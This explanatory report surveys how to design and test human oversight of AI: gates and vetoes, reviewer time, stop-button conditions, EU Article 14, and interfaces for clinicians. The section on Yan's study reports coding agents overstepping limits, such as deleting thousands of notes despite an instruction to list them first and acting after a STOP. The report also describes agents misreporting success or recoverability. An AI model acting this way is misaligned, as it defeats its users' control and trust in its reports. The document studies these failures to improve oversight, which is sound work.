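Baum and Laux distinguish being *in the loop* from being *on the loop* by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without them, so they act as a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, change or override them, so they act as a switch. An older scale of automation treats these as neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change in kind. If nobody responds, a process with a person in the loop produces no decision, while a process with a person on the loop lets every decision through.

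Approval therefore suits actions that can wait and are hard to reverse, such as deleting a database, while a veto suits cases where delay is the greater danger, such as an alarm that calls a doctor to a patient. Neither ensures that the operator pays attention. A person who has to approve every decision is also part of the process they are supposed to check, which can make it harder for them to judge that process critically. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else review patterns across many decisions, or having the interface show where the operator's decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

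Someone on the loop can intervene in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do, during operation, before a decision takes effect, or afterwards, by reviewing logs and changing how the system handles later cases. Only an intervention during operation can change the decision at hand. A review the next morning still counts as intervening during operation if the system holds its decisions until then.

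Baum and Laux illustrate this with an autonomous car. The car can't change lanes until the driver confirms, so the driver is a gate. It reroutes around traffic by itself, but the driver can override it, so for routing the driver is a switch. In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, and the driver can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, perhaps within a legal range. The claim that "the driver is in control of the car" is therefore too vague to check, and an assessor needs a separate answer for each function.

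### Whether there is time to use the control

Suppose an operator has to approve 200 cases in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If a real check takes 6 minutes, the operator can check only 80 cases, even without a break. The other 120 either wait or go through unchecked. If they can't wait, the log will show 200 approvals, with no record of which 80 were checked.

If 10 of the 200 outputs are wrong and the operator checks 80 cases at random, even perfect checking will find only four of the errors on average. Checking every case would take 20 hours, the work of two and a half operators. The operator could instead check the 80 cases with the highest uncertainty scores, provided that the model makes most of its errors on cases it scores as uncertain.

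Operators may not choose cases this way unless the interface helps them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with experience in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use the AI's known weaknesses to look for points it had wrongly awarded, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

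A veto also works only if there is enough time for the operator to notice the case, check it and decide, and for the command to reach the system. If an agent sends a refund 60 seconds after proposing it, and checking the claim takes 6 minutes, the operator can stop only the refunds that look wrong at a glance. The designer can lengthen the delay for large refunds or set a maximum amount in advance. An assessor can compare the time operators spend on each case with the time an expert needs to check it properly. If most approvals take a few seconds, the operator is probably not controlling those decisions.

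### Controls that did not do what users expected

An operator with plenty of time can still misjudge what a control covers. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) examines 30 episodes in which a coding agent did something its user believed they had ruled out, or a control such as stopping or resuming did not work as the user expected. The episodes come from public fault reports about Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI. A search found 1,161 reports, a script ranked them by how much they seemed to reveal about control, and Yan screened 106 of them.

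| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules for a project folder covered only some of the agent's work there, and a corrupted file reached the backups |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | A user asked to see a list before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
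| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in the records of ten code changes |
| The user understood the control correctly, but it failed | 3 | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's own count |

Making existing controls more reliable would have fixed few of these cases, because most users needed to know what a working control covered. In three episodes, the same problem led the software to block an action the user had clearly authorised, with no way to proceed. One user had chosen full access and turned off approval requests, but a hidden setting for each task controlled what the agent could delete. The only explanation on the screen was "blocked by policy".

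In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed the problem only after damage had occurred. Nine users noticed during the action and five after it but before any further effects. None reported noticing beforehand, partly because Yan included only episodes that involved an action or a change with real consequences, which excluded users who spotted a bad action and prevented it. Users' attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in six episodes and partly in eight, and failed in another eight. In the rest, the user made no attempt or the report didn't give the result.

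These counts don't show how common such failures are, or which product is safest. The sample favours well-documented incidents, and new kinds of fault were still appearing when Yan stopped reading. Yan did all the coding alone, with an AI assistant proposing categories, and never carried out a planned check of the coding's consistency. The study is more useful as a collection of ways controls can mislead people. Most of these users were experienced developers who could inspect logs, so operators with less technical knowledge may well have more trouble.

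### What each control has to show

Yan draws three design requirements from the episodes as proposals to test. Users should be able to see what a permission covers, what a stop command actually did, and which version of their work a recovery will restore. The same approach can be extended to other operator controls.

| Control | What to show before use | What to show after use |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The decision it would replace and the likely effect of each option | Whether the new decision reached the people and systems that act on it |
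| Stop | What is running, and whether stopping now is safe | What finished, what was cancelled and what is half done |
| Constrain | Which actions and period the limit covers, what enforces it and what can switch it off | What the limit has blocked, and how much of any quota remains |
| Correct an intermediate judgement | The judgement, the evidence for it and how it affects the output | The output before and after the correction |
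| Request information | The cost, the delay and which decision the answer could change | The answer and its source, or a notice that none arrived |
| Undo | What it will restore and what it can't reverse | The restored state, read from the records, and any effects that remain |

An **override** has to reach everyone who acts on the decision. If a doctor changes "ward" to "intensive care" on one screen but the porters' list still shows "ward", the porters will take the patient to the ward. The interface should report the override as complete only when the bed booking has changed. An agent's message that it has made the change is not enough, because the agent may report success when the change has failed.

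A stop command can halt one action and start another. One user in Yan's study typed "STOP" when an agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but then tried to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. In another episode, one part of the software reported an error even though another part had already made the change, so the user's retry duplicated the work. The interface should therefore list completed and cancelled actions separately and make it safe to repeat a command.

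A **constraint** is useful when an agent acts too fast for anyone to review each step, but the user must be able to see its limit. The interface should display an enforced spending limit differently from an instruction not to spend too much, because the agent may not follow the instruction. For a scheduled task, a counter reading "run 18 of 17" would at least have shown the user that the limit had failed.

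**Correcting an intermediate judgement** lets the operator fix one step without rejecting the whole output. A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to allow this: it first predicts features that a person can recognise, then calculates its output from those features alone. For example, a hypothetical skin model might start from a 2% risk of melanoma and add 10 percentage points for an irregular border and 8 for several colours. If it detects both, it reports a 20% risk. A dermatologist who sees that the border is regular can correct that judgement, which lowers the reported risk to 10%.

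This control lets operators contribute what they know, but only about features on the model's list. It also leaves the second step unchanged. In the invented pneumonia hospital, a doctor who corrected "no asthma" to "asthma" would see the forecast risk of death fall from 9.0% to 7.5%. The correction would be right, but the new forecast would be a worse guide to where to send the patient. Because mistaken corrections also change the output, the designer should test whether corrections by real operators improve decisions.

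A **request for information** is worthwhile only if some possible answer would change the decision. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose risk is above 50%, and this patient's risk is 63%. If a further test would move the risk to either 90% or 55%, the doctor will treat the patient either way, and the test only adds delay. But if one result would lower the risk to 20%, the test could prevent an unnecessary treatment. The interface can show these possible results beside the button that orders the test.

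After an **undo**, the operator may not know which version of the work is current. Several Codex users who resumed an interrupted task saw the history jump back to an earlier point, although their later work was still saved, so they risked doing it twice. Another user saw an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button and didn't press it, because repeating the step might have had real effects. An interface should show what "Continue" will repeat, and whether "undo" restores only the conversation or also the files and outside records. It should get this information from the system itself rather than from the agent, because an agent can be wrong about what is recoverable, as Replit's was.

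### When a stop instruction protects people

A stop button that always works is not enough to prevent harm. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, used structural causal models to work out what else is needed. They set three conditions:

- *Obedience*: the system stops whenever the operator tells it to. In symbols, P(system stops | do(operator says stop)) = 1. The "do" means that this must hold even in situations where the operator would not normally give the order.
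- *Vigilance*: the operator gives the order whenever, on the information they have, stopping would be better than continuing.
- *Caution*: on average, stopping the system leaves people no worse off than a chosen neutral level.

If all three conditions hold, the system does no harm on average. Whenever stopping would be better, the vigilant operator orders the system to stop, and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is harmless under the caution condition.

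A system that lacks caution can make stopping it more harmful than letting it continue. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database and making mistakes. Letting it finish will do $30,000 of damage, but stopping it halfway will leave both databases unusable and cost $50,000. A sensible operator lets it finish. The stop button works and the operator is paying attention, but the hospital still loses $30,000. The designer can avoid this by having the agent work in stages that each leave a usable database. Carey and Everitt also count a system as stopped only when any agents it has created have stopped too.

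The proof covers a single yes-or-no order to stop, and it requires an operator who never misses a case. An operator with 2.4 minutes for a 6-minute check can't meet that standard. Carey and Everitt also concede that vigilance and caution depend on what the operator values, which a designer can't fully write down. The three existing methods they analysed for building controllable agents guarantee the conditions only under strong assumptions. The conditions are still a useful checklist, because testing the button measures only obedience.

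### Choice and the feeling of responsibility

Interfaces sometimes limit the operator's options to prevent mistakes, but this may leave the operator with nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each of ten flights, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system left six, four, two or one of the six actions available. In the first nine flights, it always kept the correct action.

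People with one option chose correctly more often and decided faster than the other groups. They also felt less responsible for a crash, less able to affect the outcome and less knowledgeable. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The researchers conclude that a designer can remove poor options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

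But accuracy improved only when participants had no meaningful choice left. In those nine flights the AI was always right, so the drone could have acted on its advice without a person. A real system would sometimes remove the correct action, and an operator with one button could then only approve a mistake or reject everything. Participants rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions. So the experiment doesn't show that limiting choices makes human oversight safer, although the wildfire game suggests it can when the limits suit the task.

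Feeling responsible is also a poor measure of control. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, yet people with several options still reported feeling more responsible in the questionnaire afterwards. This may be partly because they had made more mistakes in earlier flights. Having several buttons may also have made them feel in control of a crash they couldn't avoid. An assessor should check whether the options lead to different outcomes before asking operators how responsible they feel.

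### Whether operators can see that they made a difference

Operators who review decisions afterwards may never learn whether their work had any effect. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors skipped most of the students' 2,493 interactions with it, but each had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, and their biggest concern was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

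In week 9, the researchers added several features to the interface. The tutors particularly valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing them with other tutors. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to keep its explanations short and give away less in its hints. Some tutors noticed the change, but their doubts about their influence persisted.

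The doubts were well founded, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them and changed the assistant only once in three months. A screen that made the tutors feel more effective would have misled them. The tutors needed a shorter route from comment to change and a record of what each comment had altered. They also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. The organisation has to set that standard before an interface can display it.

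The study covered only eight people at one university, who had the new features for about three weeks. Its main lesson probably applies to similar work, because operators who can't see the results of an intervention will struggle to judge whether to repeat it.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will require working controls for many high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't specify how well they must work. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to understand it, interpret and override its output, and intervene or stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to use it in a particular case.

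The requirement to stop in a safe state resembles Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. But the whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no maximum caseload, minimum checking time or acceptable rate of missed errors. A supplier could provide a working override for all 200 cases in the earlier example, and the wording would not explicitly rule out allowing only 2.4 minutes per case. The article's general requirement is that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could still argue that nobody can do so at that speed.

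These requirements set a number only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law may treat a second check as disproportionate.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For factory machinery, the European Commission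 must instead add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, with the same target of 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, may fill in some of the missing detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the standard, which is meant to put the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

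The division of duties between suppliers and users is another weak point. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it, while the organisation using it has to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. Overloaded operators still lack time even if the manual warns them about the bias.

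AI agents make the article harder to apply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the article's list of abilities assumes control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) responds that people can set limits before an agent acts, and matches this approach to those abilities. But it leaves open whether the supplier or the organisation using the agent should be responsible for the limits. Yan's episodes suggest that who is responsible matters, because users often relied on limits when only the supplier knew what they covered.

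Designers can start testing their controls before the standards are ready. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that a person can take control of the system at any time during operation. To test whether the person actually gains control, and not only whether the button works, the assessor should measure how long the takeover takes under a normal workload and record what the system does in the meantime.

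## Put the parts together: the Causal-Agency Framework and other designs

A doctor deciding where to send a patient needs a correct record, a risk estimate for each option and an override that changes the bed booking. Each of these is of limited use without the others. Hattab's *Causal-Agency Framework* is a proposal for building them into one system. It comes from a short workshop paper of April 2026 and rests on five claims:

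1. Interfaces that misreport what a machine is doing have killed people.
2. AI separates people's actions from the effects they can see.
3. Current explanations of AI leave out causes, uncertainty and what the user could do.
4. Designers should therefore aim for control, not trust.
5. This means rebuilding high-stakes systems, because adding explanations to finished ones is not enough.

### How well the argument holds up

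Besides the Therac-25 and Three Mile Island, Hattab cites the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people after unreliable airspeed readings left the pilots unable to diagnose a stall. These cases show that a misleading display can kill people, but they give less support to Hattab's slogan that "bad AI" is the new "bad UI" (user interface), because the machines involved did not learn from data. An AI system can also fail because its model is wrong, which a better interface can't fix.

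The claim about actions and effects draws on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that every technology extends one human ability and "amputates" another. The car, for example, extends the foot but ends the habit of walking. In Hattab's version, AI extends thinking but cuts users off from the causal chain between their intentions and the results. Someone using a simple tool feels what each movement does, but with a complex AI system they act through a process they can't see.

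Hattab treats the logic-test experiments by Fernandes and colleagues as proof of this amputation. But people in the second experiment overestimated their scores about as much without AI as with it, and the researchers measured self-assessment, not awareness of causes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran a closer test in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* and found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. According to the trade publication DHInsights, the doctors judged how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked in patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly or barely sensitive to the treatment. They still leaned towards the AI's view when the results contradicted it. This supports Hattab's worry but doesn't fit the amputation metaphor well, because the doctors could see the results and the AI's label distorted how they interpreted them.

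Doctors also had little ability to perceive causes directly, so they had little of it to lose. No doctor in the invented hospital could have seen from treating one asthma patient that intensive care protects such patients. Finding that out took records of many patients and some knowledge of how doctors chose the treatment.

Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, also worry that screens and menus weaken the link between an action and the state of the system. They propose buttons, switches and knobs that the automation can move, so the control itself shows the current setting. This would help in a vehicle or a factory, although the crew in Norman's fuel-leak case overlooked a control wheel that had turned in front of them.

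Hattab's complaint about explanations is mostly right for operators, because a feature attribution doesn't show what a treatment would do. Hattab also objects that researchers often test whether an explanation is readable or satisfying, even though a readable but misleading explanation is worse than none.

The weakest claim is that control should replace trust. Hattab calls the focus on trustworthy AI a "dangerous distraction" because it encourages people to believe in a system instead of directing it. That is a good objection to blind trust, but well-placed trust is part of control. An operator with 200 cases and time to check 80 has to decide which 120 outputs to trust unchecked. If that trust matches the system's reliability, the operator can spend their time on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

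Rejecting good advice can also lead to errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments of ear images. They switched to its answer in 395 of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time. In the 104 cases where they rejected its answer, they were right 31.7% of the time. The clinicians chose when to switch, and the rejected cases may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of trusting the AI. Across all the assessments, though, they corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's answers and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

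Hattab would judge a design by how well and how safely the person and the AI achieve the goal together. A randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, exposes a tension in this position, because by its scores a hospital would lose nothing by removing the clinician. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used an AI system as a second opinion and 85% when they used it as a first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different.

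The case for human control therefore can't rest on average performance alone. It could also rest on patients who differ from the test cases, on rare but disastrous errors, or on the need for someone to answer for the decision. The choice of measure also matters. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, agree with Hattab that trust is a poor goal for clinical tools, but they also warn against optimising performance on the AI's own task. For example, a team could get better at predicting deaths without saving any more patients.

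Hattab's call to rebuild whole systems goes further than most of the argument requires. A hospital can add a check on the bed booking, recalibrate a risk score or lengthen a veto period without replacing its model. Estimating what a treatment would change does require a causal model, but the hospital could run one alongside the old system.

### One patient through the three layers

The framework has three layers, and a pneumonia patient with asthma in the invented hospital shows how they would work together.

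The first layer is the *Causal and Uncertainty Quantification Engine*. It receives the patient's record and data on 2,000 earlier patients. Using the hospital's causal diagram, it estimates a 5% risk of death in intensive care (plausible range about 3% to 9%) and a 30% risk on the ward (about 15% to 52%). It passes on both estimates, with an explanation that the ward figure is so imprecise because only 20 asthma patients went there.

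The *Explanation and Intervention Module* turns these numbers into statements about actions. Hattab's sample messages include "High confidence, data is typical" and "Low confidence, input is novel". For this patient the module might produce "Intensive care: about 5 in 100 die. Ward: about 30 in 100, low confidence, few similar patients." It would present the place of treatment as something the doctor can change, and asthma as a fact about the patient. It would also give a doctor in a hurry just two lines, and add the assumptions for a colleague reviewing the case later.

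The doctor works with the *Human-Centered Agency Interface*, which Hattab compares to a cockpit. Unlike a read-only dashboard, a cockpit lets people act on what they read. The doctor can override the system, tell it to ignore an input, ask for more information, or supply new information and run it again.

Suppose the doctor enters that this patient's asthma is severe. The engine searches the old records and finds that all 20 asthma patients on the ward had mild asthma. The module removes the 30% figure and displays a message that the hospital has no data on patients with severe asthma treated outside intensive care. The doctor chooses intensive care, and the interface confirms the choice only after the bed booking has changed.

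In Hattab's diagram, feedback from the interface goes back only as far as the middle layer. This example needs two more connections, both to the engine. The engine has to receive the doctor's correction, or the second run will repeat the first, and the patient's eventual outcome, or its estimates will never improve.

### What the framework leaves open

Hattab's paper contains no working system, no user study and no method for obtaining the causal model. It cites UbiQTree as the computational foundation for the engine, but UbiQTree measures variation in SHAP values, so it could supply only part of the uncertainty information and none of the causal information. Hattab acknowledges that existing causal methods are inadequate for the variety of clinical settings, and that the framework depends on better ones.

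Another problem is that detecting hidden common causes often takes experiments or detailed background information, which ordinary training data usually lack. Hattab therefore wants organisations to collect data for this purpose instead of simply collecting more. Without such data, the interface may show "causal mirages", which look like the effects of actions but aren't. For example, the screen might show a 30% risk for severe asthma patients treated on the ward when their risk there would really be 60%.

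A mirage may be more dangerous than a plain risk score because it appears to answer the doctor's question. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) warns that citations, confidence scores and highlighted image regions act as signs of evidence, and that doctors may rely on an answer just because these features are present, whether or not the features support it. The study's estimates of harmful reliance are imprecise, since the AI was seldom wrong and the researchers didn't control which answers had supporting citations. Still, a causal diagram could easily have the same effect.

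Hattab also concedes that users would need training in causal inference and reading uncertainty. Without that training, they might misuse or reject the system, or become less competent. One small study suggests that the same interactive display can suit experts better than beginners. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), five senior clinicians averaged 80 with the tool and 56 without it, while three junior clinicians averaged 60 with it and about 73 without it. With only eight people, these differences could be due to chance. But screen recordings showed senior clinicians moving through the patient's history to test the model's reasoning, while junior clinicians mostly relied on its summary.

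### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes using a model whose workings people can follow, which is a simpler remedy than a causal engine. Such a model needs no second model to explain it, which matters because a separate explanation of an opaque model may misdescribe it. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model, and that most developers don't try to build a readable one. Its cautionary example is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with another company's proprietary model.

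Readable models need a fairly small number of meaningful inputs that interact in simple ways, so they suit a table of test results better than the pixels of a scan. They make errors easier to find, as Caruana's team did with the asthma pattern, but someone still has to recognise the error. A readable risk model also still gives the user only a risk score. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that such models leave the user to work out the options, their consequences and the trade-offs. He also cites experiments in which readable models and explanations had little effect on people's decisions.

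### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the system gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering and usually makes no recommendation. He compares two friends: Bluster, who always says which decision is right and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and points out its strengths and weaknesses. When Miller described them in a talk, only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster.

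In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system narrows them to three, and the doctor chooses to explore basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, first. The lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then explore the other two before deciding.

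One way to calculate the strength of each piece of evidence is its *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(sign | diagnosis) ÷ P(sign | any other diagnosis)]

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. Bleeding then triples the odds that a lesion is a basal cell carcinoma. If itching occurs in 20% of these carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, it halves the odds. If the chance of carcinoma was 20% before considering either sign, the odds were 1/4, and the two signs together change them to 1/4 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/8, a chance of 27%. Like the rule for combining a doctor's estimate with a model's, this calculation counts evidence twice if signs such as bleeding and scarring usually occur together.

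Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used this method in an experiment with 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong in half the cases. People who saw a recommendation agreed with its wrong answers 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw evidence on all three prices. The evidence group also disagreed with more of the model's correct answers (24.4% compared with 17.8%). The evidence group's probability estimates were slightly better overall, and they took no longer. But for one house, the evidence pointed strongly to the wrong price, and everyone in that group chose it.

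The largest benefit appears in a study by Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people to report illegal social media posts and choose the German legal provision each post broke.

| | AI recommends one provision | AI gives arguments on several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
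| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The small loss when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is real, a recommendation would produce more correct choices overall than arguments once the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, people would choose correctly in about 85% of cases with a recommendation and 82% with arguments. Evaluative AI therefore looks most useful as protection against a fairly unreliable model, or where following wrong advice is much worse than other mistakes. In the experiment, it did not lead people to write better justifications for their reports, and there was no sign that it made them demand removal less often when the AI suggested too broad a provision.

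In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 participants estimate whether people earned more than the median income. Those with evaluative AI did no better than those without help, and took about 52 seconds per estimate instead of 41. They had to press buttons to see the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 did so for every case. Miller had foreseen that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Participants may also have found the evidence hard to use, because it consisted of SHAP values.

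Recommendations can change how people decide without changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in word puzzles. Accuracy was similar in every group, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI, but they were the slowest, taking 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task didn't protect people from the shift. In a criminal investigation, a lower standard of evidence could mean more false accusations, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

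Evaluative AI is at least ready to try. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) provides free software that gives evidence for and against diagnoses of skin lesions. But letting the user propose the hypothesis has a risk. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that what clinicians tell an AI can lead it to give bad advice as well as good.

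Evaluative AI does not solve the asthma problem either. A version trained on the invented hospital's records would list asthma as evidence that a patient will survive, and a doctor might take that as a reason to choose the ward.

### Displays of the process and of the agent

In *ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for settings such as power plants, the display shows the physical laws and limits that govern the work, so that operators can see a problem even if nobody anticipated it. At Three Mile Island, for example, an ecological display could have plotted the coolant's pressure and temperature as a single point on a graph, with a line marking where water turns to steam. The operators would then have seen the point cross the line.

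This design needs a known mechanism and working sensors. Engineers know when water boils, but no equally exact law predicts which pneumonia patients will die. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) cites studies in which ecological designs reduced workload and improved performance in aviation, medicine and driving, and recommends the approach for generative AI. In that paper, though, the approach mainly means fitting a tool to users' expectations and showing several levels of detail at once. That could make a tool easier to use, but a display that matches a user's wrong expectations will hide the error.

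Organising information without recommending anything is a partial substitute when the mechanism is uncertain. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians tried AI support for time-critical emergencies and had fewer concerns about summaries of the patient's condition than about recommendations. Twelve of them ignored the recommendations. One surgical trainee expected the summaries to be "pretty objective". That may be too generous, because a summary that omits an abnormal reading can mislead as badly as a wrong recommendation.

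*Agent transparency displays* show what an automated agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen next. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, want information to flow both ways, so that the system also recognises what the person intends. They distinguish "soft" protection, which warns people of a danger, from "hard" protection, which stops a dangerous action. A person who misunderstands the situation can override a warning, and a sudden block can startle someone who doesn't know the system. A transparency display can help by explaining the warning or the block.

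Such a display is only as reliable as its source. The checklist for web agents that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested could be unreliable for this reason, because it relied partly on the agent's own account.

Hattab's layers don't check whether the person's goals and the system's goals are compatible. Schrills and Franke (2026) add this check in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. An accurate display and a working override won't prevent constant conflict if the software is designed to free beds while the doctor is trying to prevent deaths. They present the model as a design guide that still needs testing.

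### Choosing a design

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the mechanism and the options.

| What is known | Suitable design | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The physical mechanism, as in a cooling system | Ecological display | Laws that link the readings, and working sensors | A sensor is wrong, or the fault lies outside the mechanism shown |
| The causal diagram, and what happened under each option | Comparison of effects, as in Hattab's framework | Data on similar cases for every option | A hidden common cause produces a causal mirage |
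| The options, but not the effect of each | Evaluative AI | Time, sound evidence on every option, and users who look at it | The evidence misleads, or the AI is so accurate that a recommendation would help more |
| Neither, as when an agent does an open-ended task | Transparency display with enforced limits and undo | Logs that the agent doesn't write | The display repeats the agent's own account, or an action can't be undone |

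A readable model can supply the forecasts for any of these designs, and a developer should try one first when the inputs are few and meaningful. When people have only seconds to decide, a recommendation from a model with proven accuracy may be the better choice, because they won't have time to weigh evidence.

A single system may need more than one design. In the invented hospital, the interface could compare the two places of treatment for mild asthma, because there is some data on both. There is no data on treating severe asthma on the ward, so for those patients the interface should give the doctor the evidence on each option and leave the ward's risk blank.

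## Test whether the operator and the AI decide better together

A hospital that builds an interface for comparing treatments still has to find out whether its doctors decide better with it. Asking them whether they like it, trust it and feel they understand it is easiest, but these ratings can stay flat or even fall when decisions improve.

In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people to play managers of a bread shop, ordering loaves each day before they knew the demand. Most participants saw an algorithm's suggestion after making their own estimate. They followed it in 48.3% of rounds when demand varied widely and in 37.5% when demand was steady. Yet they trusted it less when demand varied widely, rating their trust at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 4.82 when demand was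 steady. A designer who looked only at trust would have misjudged when people relied on the algorithm more. Relying on it more would have raised earnings, since only 52 of the 609 earned more than the algorithm would have.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, found something similar with 108 people who answered questions about meals for diabetics. Showing people the AI's confidence beside their own made their answers more accurate, but their trust in the system did not rise. Ratings can reveal a confusing screen or a tool that staff will refuse to use, but they don't measure whether patients get better decisions.

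### The minimum comparison

A useful test measures the operator alone, the AI alone, and the two together, all on comparable cases. Both solo measurements are needed to tell whether the AI improved on the operator's decisions and whether the operator improved on the AI's.

The test cases need independently established outcomes, such as biopsy results, or the test will measure only agreement. The operators should be the people who will use the system, working with their normal workload and records, and they should be randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. Some of the AI's answers must be wrong, because if the AI is always right, people can score well by copying it.

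The test should also use inputs collected the way they would be in real use. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound machine that had built-in AI. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, which a test on carefully chosen images would not have shown.

### The arithmetic of overrides

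Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. An operator reviews them all, corrects 60 of the errors and wrongly reverses 45 of the 900 right decisions. That leaves

100 − 60 + 45 = 85 errors

so the operator has improved on the AI. A second operator also corrects 60 errors but wrongly reverses 90 right decisions. That leaves 130 errors, which is worse than no review at all. The break-even point is 60 wrong reversals, or 6.7% of the 900 right decisions.

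Overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. The first operator was right in 60 of 105 overrides (57%), and the second in 60 of 150 (40%).

Chen and colleagues published the counts needed to do this sum for real people. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 486 of 2,160 decisions. Participants' final answers were right in 128 of those cases, but wrong in 343 of the 1,674 cases where the AI was right. That makes 486 − 128 + 343 = 701 errors. They had made 764 errors before seeing the suggestions, so the AI helped them, but they would have made only 486 if they had accepted every suggestion.

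The result also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The next table varies the AI's error rate for the first operator, who still corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly reverses 5% of its right decisions.

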